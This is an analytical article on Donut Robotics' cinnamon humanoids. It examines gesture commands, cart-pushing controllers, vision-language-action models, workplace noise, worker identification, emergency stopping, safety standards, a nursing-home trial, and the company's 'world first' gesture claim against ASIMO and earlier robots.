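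Donut Robotics' main public example is the cinnamon mini dance in April 2026. The company hasn't explained how it processed the pop group's videos or how much engineers corrected by hand. In APOC Wire's October release, the company says its robots can acquire new movements "in a short period of time" but doesn't give a figure.

The dance was a harder test of balance and movement than the wave because the robots had to keep up with a whole routine. But the routine could have been stored in advance and started on cue, without the robots watching the singers. The studio program could start the dance the same way, using a third row that links three fingers to the stored routine.

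### What pushing a cart would involve

In the company's cart example, the robot needs more than a stored movement, because a recorded push would fail if the cart were parked half a metre to the left.

| Step | What the gesture supplies | What autonomy or an operator must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the job | "Push the cart" | Nothing more |
| Find the cart | Nothing, unless the person also points | The cart's position, and which cart if there are several |
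| Choose the destination | Nothing, unless each gesture has its own | A place on a map or a spoken instruction |
| Reach and grip the handle | Nothing | A route, foot placement and hand control |
| Push and steer | Nothing | Balance and the right force for the load |
| Avoid people | Nothing | Detection of people and a new route or a pause |
| Stop | A signal to stop early | Recognition that the cart has arrived |

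More gestures would help only a little. A site with four carts and five destinations has 20 possible combinations, while one hand can show only five finger counts. A worker could make two signs in a row, one for the cart and one for the destination, but everyone on the site would have to remember the code. A remote operator wearing a virtual-reality headset could control the robot's body and supply the missing steps. That would make the job feasible sooner, but the operator could receive the request just as easily by text message.

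Pushing a cart is difficult for a humanoid because the cart exerts an equal force backwards on the robot's hands, roughly a metre above the floor, which tends to tip it over. If the cart and its load weigh 42 kg, bringing them to half a metre per second in one second takes 21 newtons, plus whatever the wheels need to overcome friction.

The robot can compensate by leaning into the cart. Dang, Flores Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *HULK*, a study from Amazon, calculate how far the feet should move to balance such a force:

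foot offset = height of the force × force ÷ (robot's mass × g)

By this calculation, a robot with cinnamon 1's mass of 70 kg, pushing with 50 newtons at a height of one metre, would need to land its feet about 7 cm farther back relative to its body. Dang and colleagues use the calculation, with an adjustable multiplier, to guide a simulated robot during training, but the finished network runs without it.

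In practice the force isn't known in advance, because a cart may be empty one time and full of bricks the next. Murooka, Chappellet and colleagues dealt with this problem in *Humanoid Loco-Manipulations Pattern Generation and Stabilization Control* (2021), in which a humanoid called HRP-2Kai pushed a cart across a floor where the friction changed. Their controller relied on physical models of the robot and the object, whereas many newer ones learn by trial and error in simulation.

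Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ForPC*, trained a controller specifically for carts. A simulated G1 first learned to walk while random forces pulled at its palms. The researchers then kept that walking network unchanged and trained a second one, with a cart attached, to adjust the robot's speed and joints. The robot has no force sensors in its hands and receives no information about the payload. It estimates the forces from its joints' effort and movement and the cart's angle over the last 32 readings, or about two-thirds of a second.

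In simulation with a 25 kg payload, the walking network alone completed a winding route in 76.6% of 640 trials and strayed from it by about 27 cm on average. The full system, which included the extra network, completed every trial and strayed by about 7 cm. Most of the improvement in steering came from estimating the forces. All four of the cart's wheels swivelled, so the cart could drift sideways unless the robot corrected it with both hands.

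A real G1 then pushed up to 30 kg at half a metre per second, including through a narrow passage. When a worker changed the load partway through, the robot continued without software changes. This is a strong result for the pushing step, although Zou and colleagues don't report how often the real robot failed. They also cite earlier humanoid controllers that moved payloads of up to 290 kg, so weight alone needn't rule out construction work.

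Finding the cart and choosing the route were much easier in this experiment than they would be on a building site. The floor was flat, the cart carried a printed tag that the robot's camera could recognise, and a separate navigation system planned the route on a map made beforehand. Zou and colleagues leave cluttered environments to future work, including how to avoid people who walk in front of the cart.

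### How a vision-language-action model works

A VLA could take over several of these steps without a programmer writing rules for each one. It learns mostly from demonstrations how to turn an instruction, camera images and the robot's joint positions into movements. People often record these demonstrations by controlling the robot remotely.

GR00T N1, an open model from NVIDIA, has two main parts. *SignVLA* (Tan, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explains that a vision-language model processes the instruction and the images ten times a second. A second network uses its output to produce movements at 120 steps per second, in batches of 16. Each batch covers about 0.13 seconds, so the model can adjust its movements as the images change.

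The second network generates movements by removing noise, in much the same way as an AI image generator. During training, software mixes a demonstrated movement m with random noise ε:

mixture = (1 − τ) × m + τ × ε

The number τ, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of noise. The network receives the mixture and learns to predict ε − m, the difference between the noise and the movement. For example, if an elbow angle is m = 0.2 radians, with ε = 1.0 and τ = 0.5, the mixture is 0.6 and the correct prediction is 0.8. Subtracting τ × 0.8, or 0.4, from the mixture gives the original angle of 0.2. When the robot is working, there is no demonstrated movement to recover, so the network starts from pure noise and removes it in a few steps, guided by the images and the instruction.

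On a humanoid, the VLA usually passes its output to a whole-body controller such as SONIC, which handles balance. Luo and colleagues found that a VLA succeeded in an average of 68% of attempts across three tasks when it predicted SONIC's compressed movement codes, but only 27% when it predicted full body poses. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHLM*, instead built a VLA that controls all of a humanoid's joints directly. They found that earlier training on wheeled and stationary two-armed robots carried over surprisingly well to a walking one.

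A VLA would be most useful for finding, approaching and gripping the cart's handle. It would be less suited to a long trip across a site if it responded only to what was in view. A developer could therefore use a map for the route, a force-aware controller like ForPC for the push, and the VLA for the start and the end.

### Results on comparable tasks

*MotionWAM* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested almost exactly the relevant task. The researchers told a G1 to push a cart forward and put the clothes from a table into it. Unlike a standard VLA, their system uses a model trained to predict how a video will continue in place of the VLM. It completed the cart task in 15 of 20 attempts. Across nine tasks it averaged 76.1%, compared with 43.9% for the best VLA the researchers trained on the same demonstrations.

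| System | Task on a real humanoid | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Push a cart and load clothes into it | 15 of 20 |
| Luo and colleagues, with a VLA | Put a drill in a box and carry the box to a shelf | 7 of 10 |
| Luo and colleagues, with a VLA | Carry a can to a bin, open the lid with a pedal and throw the can in | 6 of 10 |

There were few trials. Fifteen successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 53% to 89%. Even at 75%, a robot asked to move 40 carts a day would fail with about ten of them, and someone would have to help.

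A newer method did better on household work. *CHAMP* (2026) reports 64 successes in 70 real-world trials (about 91%) across seven tasks, including loading laundry and making a bed. Two rival systems managed 57% and 61%. In one test, an experimenter wiped up a cola spill just as the robot was reaching for a cloth, and the robot withdrew its hand. A robot replaying a stored wiping movement would have gone on to wipe the clean table. The robot had no force feedback, though, and *CHAMP* links some failures to this. The lack of force feedback would be a more serious handicap with a loaded cart.

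Robots have also become better at recovering when people interfere. *Workhorse* (2026) describes a G1 that stayed on its feet while someone pushed and kicked it. When someone took its box away, it reached again or walked to another box. It also pushed a 14 kg rolling suitcase to a shelf. The researchers demonstrated these behaviours on the robot but measured success rates only in simulation, and they trained separate networks for each task.

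Training data may be a bigger obstacle for Donut Robotics than the choice of model. Zheng and colleagues trained their model on about 2,100 hours of first-person video and on data from other G1 robots, then collected 200 demonstrations for each task. Without the data from other G1s, success on the cart task fell from 75% to 30%. Their system also tended to stall when the object left the camera's view, and they didn't test it on objects chosen to be unfamiliar. cinnamon 1 would probably need many demonstrations on its own body, plus more for each new kind of cart.

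Donut Robotics describes the VLA as the most important part of a humanoid, but it has only begun developing its own, and Ono admits that humanoids can still do little. A cart demonstration is still possible soon, particularly with a tagged cart and a fixed route, but these limits make unsupervised work on a building site unlikely in the near term.

### Giving a VLA instructions by hand

Most vision-language-action models (VLAs) take written instructions, so a developer can add gestures by turning them into text first. In the system built by Tan and colleagues, a person spells out a command such as "GRAB APPLE" in the American Sign Language alphabet. The software accepts a letter only after it has been the main one detected across several recent frames. It then replaces each spelled word with the closest one in a small dictionary, meaning the one that requires the fewest letters to be added,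 removed or changed. For example, "APLE" becomes "APPLE" because it is one letter away.

GR00T N1 succeeded in 84.7% of tasks with these signed commands, compared with 86.5% with typed text. The small gap makes sense, since the VLA receives much the same sentence either way. Without the smoothing, the score for signs was 79.3%. Tan and colleagues call the results preliminary. They describe a physical robot arm, but a follow-up by members of the same group lists training and testing on that arm as future work, so it is unclear how much of the score came from a real robot.

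That follow-up, also titled *SignVLA* (Bai, Tan and colleagues, 2026), replaced spelling with 33 signs for whole words. Its software accepts a sign after three matching frames, then waits at least eight frames before accepting another. This prevents repeated commands, much as the "ready" mark in the gesture table does. GR00T completed between 94.5% and 98.5% of tasks in four sets of simulated tests.

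Those scores leave out mistakes in reading the signs, because the researchers started each test with the correct instruction. The recogniser identified 88.9% of single signs correctly. If a command needed three signs and the errors were unrelated, it would get the whole command right about 70% of the time. Some errors would also be worse than others, since the software tended to confuse "give", "take" and "stop".

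Donut Robotics could use a simpler version of this approach, in which a table maps one raised finger to the sentence "push the cart in front of you to the lift". Users would not have to learn to spell with their hands, and the company could change the destination by editing the sentence. But a fixed sentence leaves out where the person is pointing, which a system like GesVLA would keep.

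## Gesture commands in noisy and crowded workplaces

Donut Robotics argues for hand signals mainly on the grounds that construction sites and airports are noisy. Its shareholders include the building renovator MBS and the operator of Haneda Airport's terminals, according to its July slides. Noise is a strong reason to prefer gestures to a microphone on the robot, but a much weaker reason to prefer them to a headset.

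### Speech in machinery noise

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the strength of a wanted sound with the strength of the other sound reaching a microphone:

signal-to-noise ratio in dB = 10 × log₁₀(speech power ÷ noise power) = speech level − noise level

Suppose a worker stands a metre from the robot and speaks normally, so that the voice reaches its microphone at 65 dB while the machinery noise there is 85 dB. The speech-to-noise ratio is −20 dB, so the noise has 100 times the power of the speech. In the open, a voice loses about 6 dB each time the distance doubles, so from four metres away the ratio is about −32 dB. Shouting might add 20 dB, which at one metre would only make the voice as loud as the machines.

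Noise does not affect a camera image. *Evaluating Pointing Gestures for Target Selection in Human-Robot Collaboration*, a 2025 study of pointing at objects for a robot to pick up, gives this reason for using gestures in industry.

A headset also solves most of the problem. Moving the microphone from one metre to five centimetres from the speaker's lips raises the voice level by 20 × log₁₀(100 ÷ 5), or 26 dB. The voice then reaches the microphone at 91 dB, 6 dB above the machinery, and a directional microphone would improve the ratio further.

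Workers may also not hear a robot ask "Which cart?", because employers commonly provide hearing protection at noise levels of around 85 dB. A robot that takes gesture commands on a loud site therefore needs a silent way to respond, such as a light, a screen or a nod.

Gesture commands suit some parts of an airport better than others. On the apron, where aircraft park, engines are loud and ground crews already use hand signals to guide pilots. A terminal is quieter, but it is full of people waving to relatives and pointing at departure boards. Some gestures also mean different things to different travellers. The usual Japanese way to call someone over, with the palm down and the fingers flapping, can look like "go away" to a visitor from Europe.

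### Headsets, controllers and rings

| Method | What the worker needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hand signal to a camera | A free hand and a clear view between hand and robot | Ordinary movements can look like commands |
| Headset | A microphone close to the mouth | Each person needs one, and it has to fit with a helmet and ear protection |
| Handheld controller | At least one hand to hold it | Someone has to carry it and pass it on |
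| Smart ring or wristband | A paired device and a hand that can move | It needs charging and can also react to ordinary movements |

Hand signals are the only method in the table that requires no equipment for each worker, which matters on a building site, where subcontractors come and go. But a worker carrying a plank or holding on to a ladder may not have a hand free, whereas a headset would still work. The robot can also lose sight of the worker. For example, if it pushes a cart stacked to head height, the load may block its front camera. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) adds that reflections and dust can disrupt robots' perception in industrial use.

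A ring needs no line of sight because it measures the finger's movement directly. *OpenZilo* (2026) describes an open smart-ring platform for controlling robots, and emphasises that unintended activations matter as well as accuracy. It cites a method by Lee and Kim for ignoring movements that aren't gestures. The method compares each movement with a separate model for each command and with a general model built from parts of all of them. It accepts a command only if that command's model fits the movement better than the general one.

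Radar is another option, and it works in the dark. *Gesture-Based Robot Control Integrating Mm-wave Radar and Behavior Trees*, a 2025 study of touchless control of a robot arm, reports 93.7% accuracy after retraining with updated data. Recall, the share of genuine examples the system recognised, was lower at 84.3%. If that figure is an average across the gestures, the system missed a typical gesture about one time in six. It takes no pictures, which would be an advantage in a bedroom or changing area.

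### Trials with people and robots

The largest of these trials, *Walk Along* (Zhang, Van der Linden and colleagues, 2025), compared voice and gesture commands. At Delft University of Technology, 218 people steered Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, along a route with ten right-angle turns. Each person completed the route four times, using voice and gestures, both while standing still and while walking with the robot. An augmented-reality headset picked up the commands, and people had to hold each gesture for at least 2.1 seconds.

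| Measure | Voice | Gesture |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time between commands | 5.50 s | 5.96 s |
| Average number of commands (minimum 23) | 24.26 | 23.74 |
| "The robot properly picked up my control commands" (1–5) | 4.60 | 4.22 |
| Commands matched the robot's motion intuitively (1–5) | 4.40 | 4.17 |
| Trials with a gap of more than 20 s between commands | 25 | 69 |

Voice was slightly faster and more popular, although 29% of participants preferred gestures. People needed fewer commands with gestures, partly because they sometimes repeated a spoken command when the robot didn't respond at once, which made it carry out the command twice. Gaps of more than 20 seconds, which are more worrying for a workplace, occurred in about 16% of gesture trials and 6% of voice trials. Zhang and colleagues take them as a sign that the system had trouble detecting some people's hands.

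Gestures would compare better with speech on a building site than in this laboratory experiment, where there was no machinery noise. But nearly all the participants were engineering students in their twenties. The headset also viewed their hands from close up, whereas cinnamon 1 has to find a hand from wherever it is standing.

*FR-GESTURE* (2026) comes closer to outdoor work. It is a collection of images for training ground robots to obey firefighters and other first responders, with 3,312 samples of 12 signals recorded indoors and outdoors at distances of one to seven metres. Experienced responders helped refine the signals, several of which use both arms. To call the robot over, for instance, a responder points to the head with both hands. Such large signals are easier to see from a distance than a finger count, but they occupy both hands. Only seven people appear in the collection, so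 a system trained on it might do worse with an unfamiliar crew. An earlier collection for construction machinery, which *FR-GESTURE* lists for comparison, has only 364 samples of 11 gestures.

Donut Robotics does not appear to have published a trial of gesture control on a building site or at an airport. Its claim that the method helps in such places is plausible, but it relies on the company's own statements.

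### Deciding whether a gesture is an order

A robot has to identify the shape of the hand and determine whether the person meant to address it and is allowed to give the order.

Suppose 20 people work within view of the robot, and each makes three movements an hour that look like a command. The robot could then act up to 60 times an hour when nobody meant to give a command. If ignoring people who aren't facing it removes 95% of these false triggers, three an hour remain. If the robot also obeys only two of the 20 people and identifies everyone correctly, the rate falls to about one every three hours.

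That is still too often for a robot pushing a loaded cart. For risky actions, the robot could point at the cart, show a light and wait for a second gesture. If one look-alike in 100 were followed by an accidental confirmation, false triggers would fall to about one every 330 hours. Confirmation would add a second or two of waiting and give the robot another chance to miss a genuine signal, so it would make little sense for a wave.

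Developers can also require people to switch gesture control on. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, a 2026 study of robot control through muscle signals, users start and stop gesture mode by voice. A building site would need a silent equivalent, such as holding up an open hand until the robot shows a light. WaveArm, a robot arm from a June 2026 hackathon in Milan, also checks whether the person appears engaged and able to control it safely, according to Interhuman AI, which sponsored the event. A screen turns green or red to show whether movement is viable.

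A robot also needs a rule for handling conflicting commands. *Towards Intuitive Human-Robot Interaction through Embodied Gesture-Driven Control with Woven Tactile Skins*, a 2025 study of a touch-sensitive robot arm, describes a system in which a new gesture replaces the current one after 0.1 seconds. This makes sense when one person has a hand on the arm, but if two people were signalling to a humanoid across a site, the same rule could make it turn back and forth between them.

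The robot would be safer if it obeyed the person who gave the current order until that person released it or left its view. If a second authorised person signalled something different, the robot could pause and show that it had received conflicting orders. Several people could then direct the robot, as the company suggests, but only one at a time.

### What crane signals have already settled

Crane crews have long dealt with the same problems. Japan's crane safety rules require employers to establish a set of signals and appoint someone to give them. American rules add two requirements that would suit a robot: operators must obey a stop signal from anyone, and must stop if they lose sight of the signaller during work that depends on signals.

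The standard American signals mostly use the whole arm. To signal "stop", a person extends one arm to the side with the palm down and swings it back and forth. The emergency stop uses both arms. These movements are much easier to see than two raised fingers, even when the signaller is wearing gloves.

The gestures from the July demonstration could be dangerous on a site with a crane. A signaller asks a crane operator to hoist a load by pointing an index finger upwards and moving it in small circles. In a single camera frame, this looks like one raised finger. If one finger also meant "push the cart", the robot could start moving underneath the rising load. A site would have to choose robot signals that can't be confused with those its crews already use.

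### Front and rear cameras

News On Japan reported in September that registered workers could control the newer cinnamon 2 from in front or behind. Cinnamon 1 has a rear camera for the same purpose. Two cameras can cover the full circle around a robot only if each lens takes in at least 180 degrees, and such lenses are likely to distort hands near the edges of the image.

Unlike a finger count, a pointing gesture depends on which way the worker faces relative to the robot. A worker facing the robot who points to their own left is pointing to the robot's right. A worker standing behind the robot and facing the same way shares its left and right. The software therefore has to work out where the arm points in the room before turning the gesture into a movement.

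In the Delft experiment, participants who stood still while gesturing often found the left and right commands confusing because the robot was sometimes facing them. They rated gestures 3.96 out of 5 for intuitiveness when standing still and 4.37 when walking with the robot. Pointing at the destination would avoid the problem, because the destination is the same whichever way the robot faces.

### Registered users, helmets and masks

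cinnamon 2 reportedly confirms a person's identity before it obeys a gesture. If it does so by face recognition, a helmet alone should leave enough of the face visible at close range. A dust mask and safety glasses would hide most of what remains, and a camera behind the worker sees no face at all.

A company could choose from several other methods:

- **A printed code on the helmet** can be visible from behind, but anyone who borrows the helmet also borrows the authority.
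- **A radio badge** works through a mask and in the dark. The robot must still match the badge to the right person when two workers stand close together.
- **A wristband with a motion sensor** can link the badge to the gesture. If the camera sees a hand rise at the same moment as the wristband records the movement, the two probably belong to the same person.
- **Checking in at the start of a shift** lets the robot see the worker's face once without a mask and then follow that person by clothing and position. The worker has to check in again if the robot loses track.

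A badge or wristband would be the most practical choice on a dusty site, but workers would lose some of the convenience of using bare hands. If every worker has to wear a device anyway, the employer could also consider a headset.

Industrial robots already have controls that limit who can change their operating mode. According to ANSI, the American standards body, the current international standard for industrial robots calls for a mode selector that staff can lock in each position, for instance with a key. An access code can serve the same purpose. A supervisor could similarly unlock gesture control for named workers at the start of a shift.

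Identity checks also raise privacy questions, since the robot has to look at everyone to find the few people it should obey. Japan's privacy law treats facial measurements used for recognition as personal information, so an employer has to specify what it will use them for. A worker who agrees to a face scan for moving carts has not necessarily agreed to have their break times recorded. Airport passengers have even less opportunity to agree.

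The patrol function makes these questions more pressing, because cinnamon 2 can send photographs of people to a management department. Who can see the photographs, how long the company keeps them and what happens after a mistaken report matter more than the gesture itself. Developers could reduce the risk by processing video on the robot, deleting it within seconds and keeping only the command and the time.

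*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that most focused on physical safety, with less attention to cybersecurity, standards and social questions, including data protection.

### Stopping a robot on two legs

A stop signal should work for anyone, including visitors the robot has never seen. The robot should also need less evidence for it than for other commands, because missing a stop signal can injure somebody, while stopping unnecessarily wastes a few seconds. At half a metre per second, a robot would travel about a metre while a person held a gesture for the 2.1 seconds required in the Delft experiment. If it needed only five matching frames from a 30-frame-per-second camera, it would travel about 8 cm before recognising the signal.

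Even a fast gesture can't be the only way to stop the robot. A person whose arm is trapped may be unable to signal, and someone in danger may jump back without making a gesture the robot recognises. The robot also needs a physical stop button, sensors that detect contact and software that slows it down when people come close.

With most machines, an emergency stop can cut the power immediately. A robot arm bolted to the floor has brakes that hold it in place, but a standing humanoid stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints. In the simplest model, a rigid body balancing on a point tips over at an increasing rate:

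distance off balance after t seconds = starting distance × cosh(t × √(g/h))

With the centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor, a body that starts 1 cm off balance is about 14 cm off balance after one second. If a rigid pole as tall as cinnamon 1 toppled, its upper end would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second. A real robot's knees would probably fold first and soften the fall, but 70 kg would still land on whatever was beside it.

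Stopping in stages is usually safer for a humanoid robot. The robot takes any step it needs to regain its balance, stands still, lowers itself into a crouch or onto a support, and then cuts the power. An immediate power cut should remain available for cases such as an arm crushing someone, when a fall may be less dangerous. Designers also have to plan for a flat battery or a computer crash, because the robot would have no time to crouch.

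Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that China's first national standards for humanoids, six in all, take effect on 1 April 2027. For balance control, they require a robot to update its information about its own joints and posture at least 200 times a second. They also recommend a maximum speed of 0.5 metres per second close to people. The standards don't bind employers in Japan, but the recommended speed limit is a sensible starting point.

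### Which safety standards apply

International standards still leave a gap for robots like cinnamon 1. In its proposal for a new standard, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) said that its rules for industrial robots don't address the risks of moving around, its rules for driverless trucks exclude robots that balance actively, and its rules for service robots don't cover industrial sites.

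| Standard | Subject | Status | Likely use for a humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 | Industrial robots and their installation | Current editions published in February 2025 | Partial guidance in factories |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots | 2014 edition in force; replacement at final-draft stage in June 2026 | Airport terminals and nursing homes |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that balance actively | Committee draft in June 2026 | Factories and probably closed building sites |

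ISO 10218 has one part for robot manufacturers and another for the companies that install the robots. Part 1 excludes healthcare robots, as well as service robots that the public can reach (ISO, 2025). Part 2 covers installation, operation and maintenance.

ISO registered the final draft of the replacement for ISO 13482 on 24 July 2025 and still listed it as awaiting approval in June 2026. The new standard will cover service robots for personal and commercial use, but not for medical use.

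ISO 25785-1 is the most relevant to the company's construction plans and the furthest from completion. The draft states that such robots "could become unstable in the absence of power". It applies to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, which would include a fenced building site but not an airport concourse. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. The standard might therefore not cover a humanoid steered continuously by hand signals, but it would cover one that receives an order to move a cart and finds its own way. A second part will cover how companies integrate such robots into their workplaces.

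None of these standards provides a shared vocabulary of gestures for humanoids. The HRI4Humanoids working-group survey *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots* asks experts for input on pointing, body movements and other social behaviour. Until a shared vocabulary exists, two manufacturers could give a raised hand opposite meanings. Ono, the chief executive of Donut Robotics, has called for "safety and rules now", but the company's product page and October press release don't name a safety standard that cinnamon 1 meets.

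### Deaf users and people with limited hand movement

The company suggests that gesture control may be easier for people with hearing impairments, and participants in the July broadcast said it could be useful for disabled people in general. The company's suggestion is reasonable for deaf people who don't use speech, since they can't command a robot that accepts only spoken commands.

Gestures could let a deaf user give commands, but cinnamon 1 answered aloud in the studio, so the user would need the reply as text, a light or a sign. Deaf workers would also have to learn the robot's gestures like everyone else, because raising one or two fingers isn't sign language, which has its own grammar and also uses facial expressions and movement. A touchscreen could offer more commands and also display the replies.

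The broader claim is weaker because hand signals create a new barrier for people with arthritis, tremor, paralysis or missing fingers. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Chivarov and colleagues in which older adults and people with disabilities controlled a mobile robot. Participants liked gestures less than voice or a joystick and found them more tiring.

Sensors on the skin may help some of these people. Electromyography (EMG) measures the small voltages that muscles produce and can detect activity too weak to move a hand visibly. The home-robot study mentioned earlier uses it for people with quadriplegia, which affects all four limbs. They can also ask questions about the controls aloud and hear the answers. A robot that offers voice, touch, gestures and a button would be more accessible than one designed mainly around hand signals.

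### The nursing-home trial with Charm Care

Noise is a much smaller problem in Charm Care's nursing homes, where the trial of cinnamon 1 began in July 2026. The October release carried by APOC Wire mentions nursing homes in one passage and a single facility in another, so it is unclear how many homes are in the trial.

The companies describe the patrol functions as complete but plan to enhance them, and they still have to develop support for nurse calls. Patrols are a natural place to start. Ono told News On Japan in September that a robot doesn't need fully autonomous movement at first to do useful security work. Answering a nurse call is much harder because the robot would have to find the right room, understand the resident's request and recognise when it needs a human carer. The roadmap in Donut Robotics' July slides also includes more ambitious care tasks, such as serving meal trays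 and helping to change a person's position in bed.

The release also reports that residents responded positively, but it doesn't give the number of residents, the questions they answered, how many hours the robot worked, or how often it fell or needed help. The companies are the only source for both the residents' reactions and the claim that patrol is complete, and Charm Care, which invested ¥300 million in Donut Robotics, has a financial interest in the robot's success.

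Charm Care has published more detailed results before. Its *業務用清掃ロボット「PUDU CC1」の試験導入をチャームプレミアグラン御殿山弐番館にて実施* (2024) describes an 18-day trial of a cleaning robot on two floors of one home. The robot cleaned about 4,617 square metres in 10 hours and 43 minutes. The company estimated that the robot would free 90 hours of staff time a month and save ¥103,000, or 67% of the cost of cleaning the floors by hand.

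Those figures are somewhat optimistic. Staff cleaning would cost ¥153,000 a month, and the price of a ¥3 million robot, spread over five years, is ¥50,000 a month. That accounts for the whole difference, so the estimate omits repairs, electricity and the time staff spend looking after the machine. Readers can still check the calculation, which they can't do for the cinnamon trial.

There is also some independent evidence on robots in Japanese nursing homes, though not on humanoids in particular. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* used regional differences in robot subsidies to estimate how adopting robots affects staffing. This helps separate the robots' effect from other differences between homes, such as better-run homes being more likely to buy them. Robot use made it easier for homes to retain staff and led them to employ more care workers and nurses on flexible terms. Charm Care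 could collect similar evidence by recording staff hours, response times and turnover in homes with and without cinnamon.

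## Whether the technology was a world first

cinnamon 1 was not the first humanoid to recognise gestures or to obey them. Honda's ASIMO, a child-sized walking robot, waved back at people and walked where they pointed in December 2002, more than 23 years before Donut Robotics launched its robot. A narrower claim could still be true, because the company may have found a new method or a new combination of features, but it hasn't published enough for anyone to check.

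### The wording of the claim

News On Japan reported in July on "world-first gesture-recognition technology," a claim that, taken literally, would cover any machine that recognizes gestures. Donut Robotics limits its claim to gesture control of humanoids. The company has applied for a patent, but the October release carried by APOC Wire doesn't explain what is new about the method.

That leaves four ways to understand the claim.

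| cinnamon 1 was the first... | Verdict |
|---|---|
| robot to recognise gestures | False. Other robots did so in the 1990s |
| humanoid to recognise gestures | False. ASIMO did so in 2002 |
| humanoid that people command with finger gestures | False if gestures on a touchscreen count, unproven if the robot has to see the fingers |
| humanoid with some particular combination of features | Possible, but the company hasn't said which combination |

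### Gesture-reading robots of the 1990s

By 1996, researchers had built a mobile robot with stereo cameras that recognised pointing and other natural gestures in real time. *A neural-network based approach for recognition of pose and motion gestures* (Waldherr, Thrun and Romero, 1998) described a robot that also did some work in response to gestures. It followed a person through offices, tracking them by colour as the lighting changed, and its neural networks recognised fixed arm poses as well as movements such as waving. The person led it to places that needed cleaning, where it picked up rubbish and took it to the nearest bin. This robot was not a humanoid, but its job was closer to the cart-pushing that Donut Robotics has in mind than anything cinnamon 1 did in the studio.

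The argument for using gestures in noisy places is just as old. Boehme, Brakensiek and colleagues (1998), in *Neural Networks for Gesture-based Remote Control of a Mobile Robot*, imagined their wheeled robot MILVA carrying luggage at a railway station or an airport, where they thought crowds and noise might make gestures the only possible way to communicate with it. They assigned an action in advance to each of a small set of poses, as Donut Robotics did for the broadcast. For instance, a "hello" pose could call the robot over, unless an obstacle stood in the way.

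MILVA was unfinished, however. The researchers had tried out the navigation on a miniature robot but had not yet built the step that would compare a person's pose with the stored ones. Their paper is good evidence that the idea was public in 1998, but not that it worked.

Other researchers recognized hand gestures without a camera. *An Architecture for Gesture Based Control of Mobile Robots*, a 1999 study from Carnegie Mellon University, describes a data glove that recorded the positions of the wearer's hand. The software recognized six gestures within continuous movement and converted them into robot commands. In one mode, the wearer could make the robot speed up, slow down or turn.

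In the early 2000s, researchers in Karlsruhe developed a way for household robots to recognize pointing gestures. They tracked a person's head and hands with a stereo camera and found that recognition was much more accurate when it took into account which way the head was turned. Their work was a recognition method, not a humanoid that acted on commands, so it counts against only the broadest version of the world-first claim.

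### ASIMO in 2002

ASIMO is much closer to cinnamon 1. Honda's *Introducing a New ASIMO Featuring Intelligence Technology* (2002) explains that the robot used a camera in its head to interpret the position and movement of a person's hand. It could return a wave, shake an offered hand, and walk to a spot that someone indicated. Honda called the first of these gesture recognition and the other two posture recognition, but all three fit the usual meaning of gesture recognition.

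Honda also demonstrated ASIMO to reporters at its Tokyo headquarters. Associated Press' *Honda Shows Off Upgraded Robot* (2002) describes it moving in the direction a person pointed and announcing, "I will go where you instruct." It also recognized an arm circling above the head as a signal to come. These gestures were commands, whereas a wave could be just a greeting, so ASIMO had gesture control as well as gesture recognition.

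The July demonstration was similar in that a walking humanoid saw a hand signal and responded with a movement. ASIMO's response to pointing was more demanding than a wave or a bow, because the robot had to work out from the gesture where to go. The main advantage of cinnamon 1 was that it told one finger from two, whereas Honda's examples used the arm or the whole hand.

cinnamon 1 may well be more reliable, given how much computer vision has improved since 2002. Neither demonstration came with error rates, so nobody can compare them. Better performance would be a good reason to buy the newer robot, but it wouldn't make that robot the first.

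The claim would be hard to defend even if Donut Robotics limited it to commercial humanoids. Honda planned to rent out the new ASIMO from January 2003, for $162,000 a year according to the Associated Press. Seven Japanese companies were already renting ASIMO at the time. Later in the decade, Honda also patented methods of recognizing gestures, including one for interpreting hand shapes as instructions to a machine.

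In 2002, Honda also claimed a world first, calling ASIMO the first humanoid with "such a broad range of intelligent capabilities". This claim is almost impossible to disprove because Honda didn't say how broad the range had to be.

### Later humanoids with gesture functions

In 2009, a robot called PR2 stopped and started when someone held a hand up to its stereo camera. Willow Garage's *Hand Detection and Image Descriptors* (2009) presents this as a way for people without a keyboard or joystick to influence an autonomous robot that wanders into their group. PR2 has a head and two arms but moves on wheels, so it is a humanoid only under the broader definition.

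Canal, Escalera and Angulo (2016) tested a research system that combined NAO, a small walking humanoid, with a wheeled robot, two laptops and a Kinect depth sensor. They tested it both in a laboratory and with members of the public. A person could point at an object, and if it was unclear which one they meant, the robot used speech or further gestures to find out. Neither the wave nor the bow in July required anything like this, although the NAO system was an experiment and not a function that came with the robot.

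Some robots did come with gesture functions. WowWee's MiP, a toy with a humanoid upper body on two wheels, went on sale in 2014 and moved when someone swiped a hand in front of it. SoftBank's Pepper, a wheeled humanoid that greeted customers in many shops, had software that could detect a person waving, and developers could choose its response.

### Finger gestures

Donut Robotics has a better case if the claim is specifically about fingers. The closest early example is *Walky*, a Japanese project in which users moved two fingers like a pair of legs to imitate walking, running, kicking or turning. The system passed both the action and its speed to a two-legged robot (Sugiura, Kakehi and colleagues, 2009).

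Headlines linked from the Walky project's page describe its finger gestures as multi-touch gestures on an iPhone, so the phone sensed the fingers and the robot didn't have to see them. Donut Robotics could fairly object that this is closer to a remote control than to a robot that understands hand signals. But if "commanded by finger gestures" is taken literally, Walky did it 16 years before cinnamon 1.

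If the claim instead covers only a walking humanoid that uses its own camera to recognize the user's finger gestures, none of the robots described above matches it exactly. ASIMO walked and had a camera, but it responded to larger gestures. Walky took finger commands through a touchscreen.

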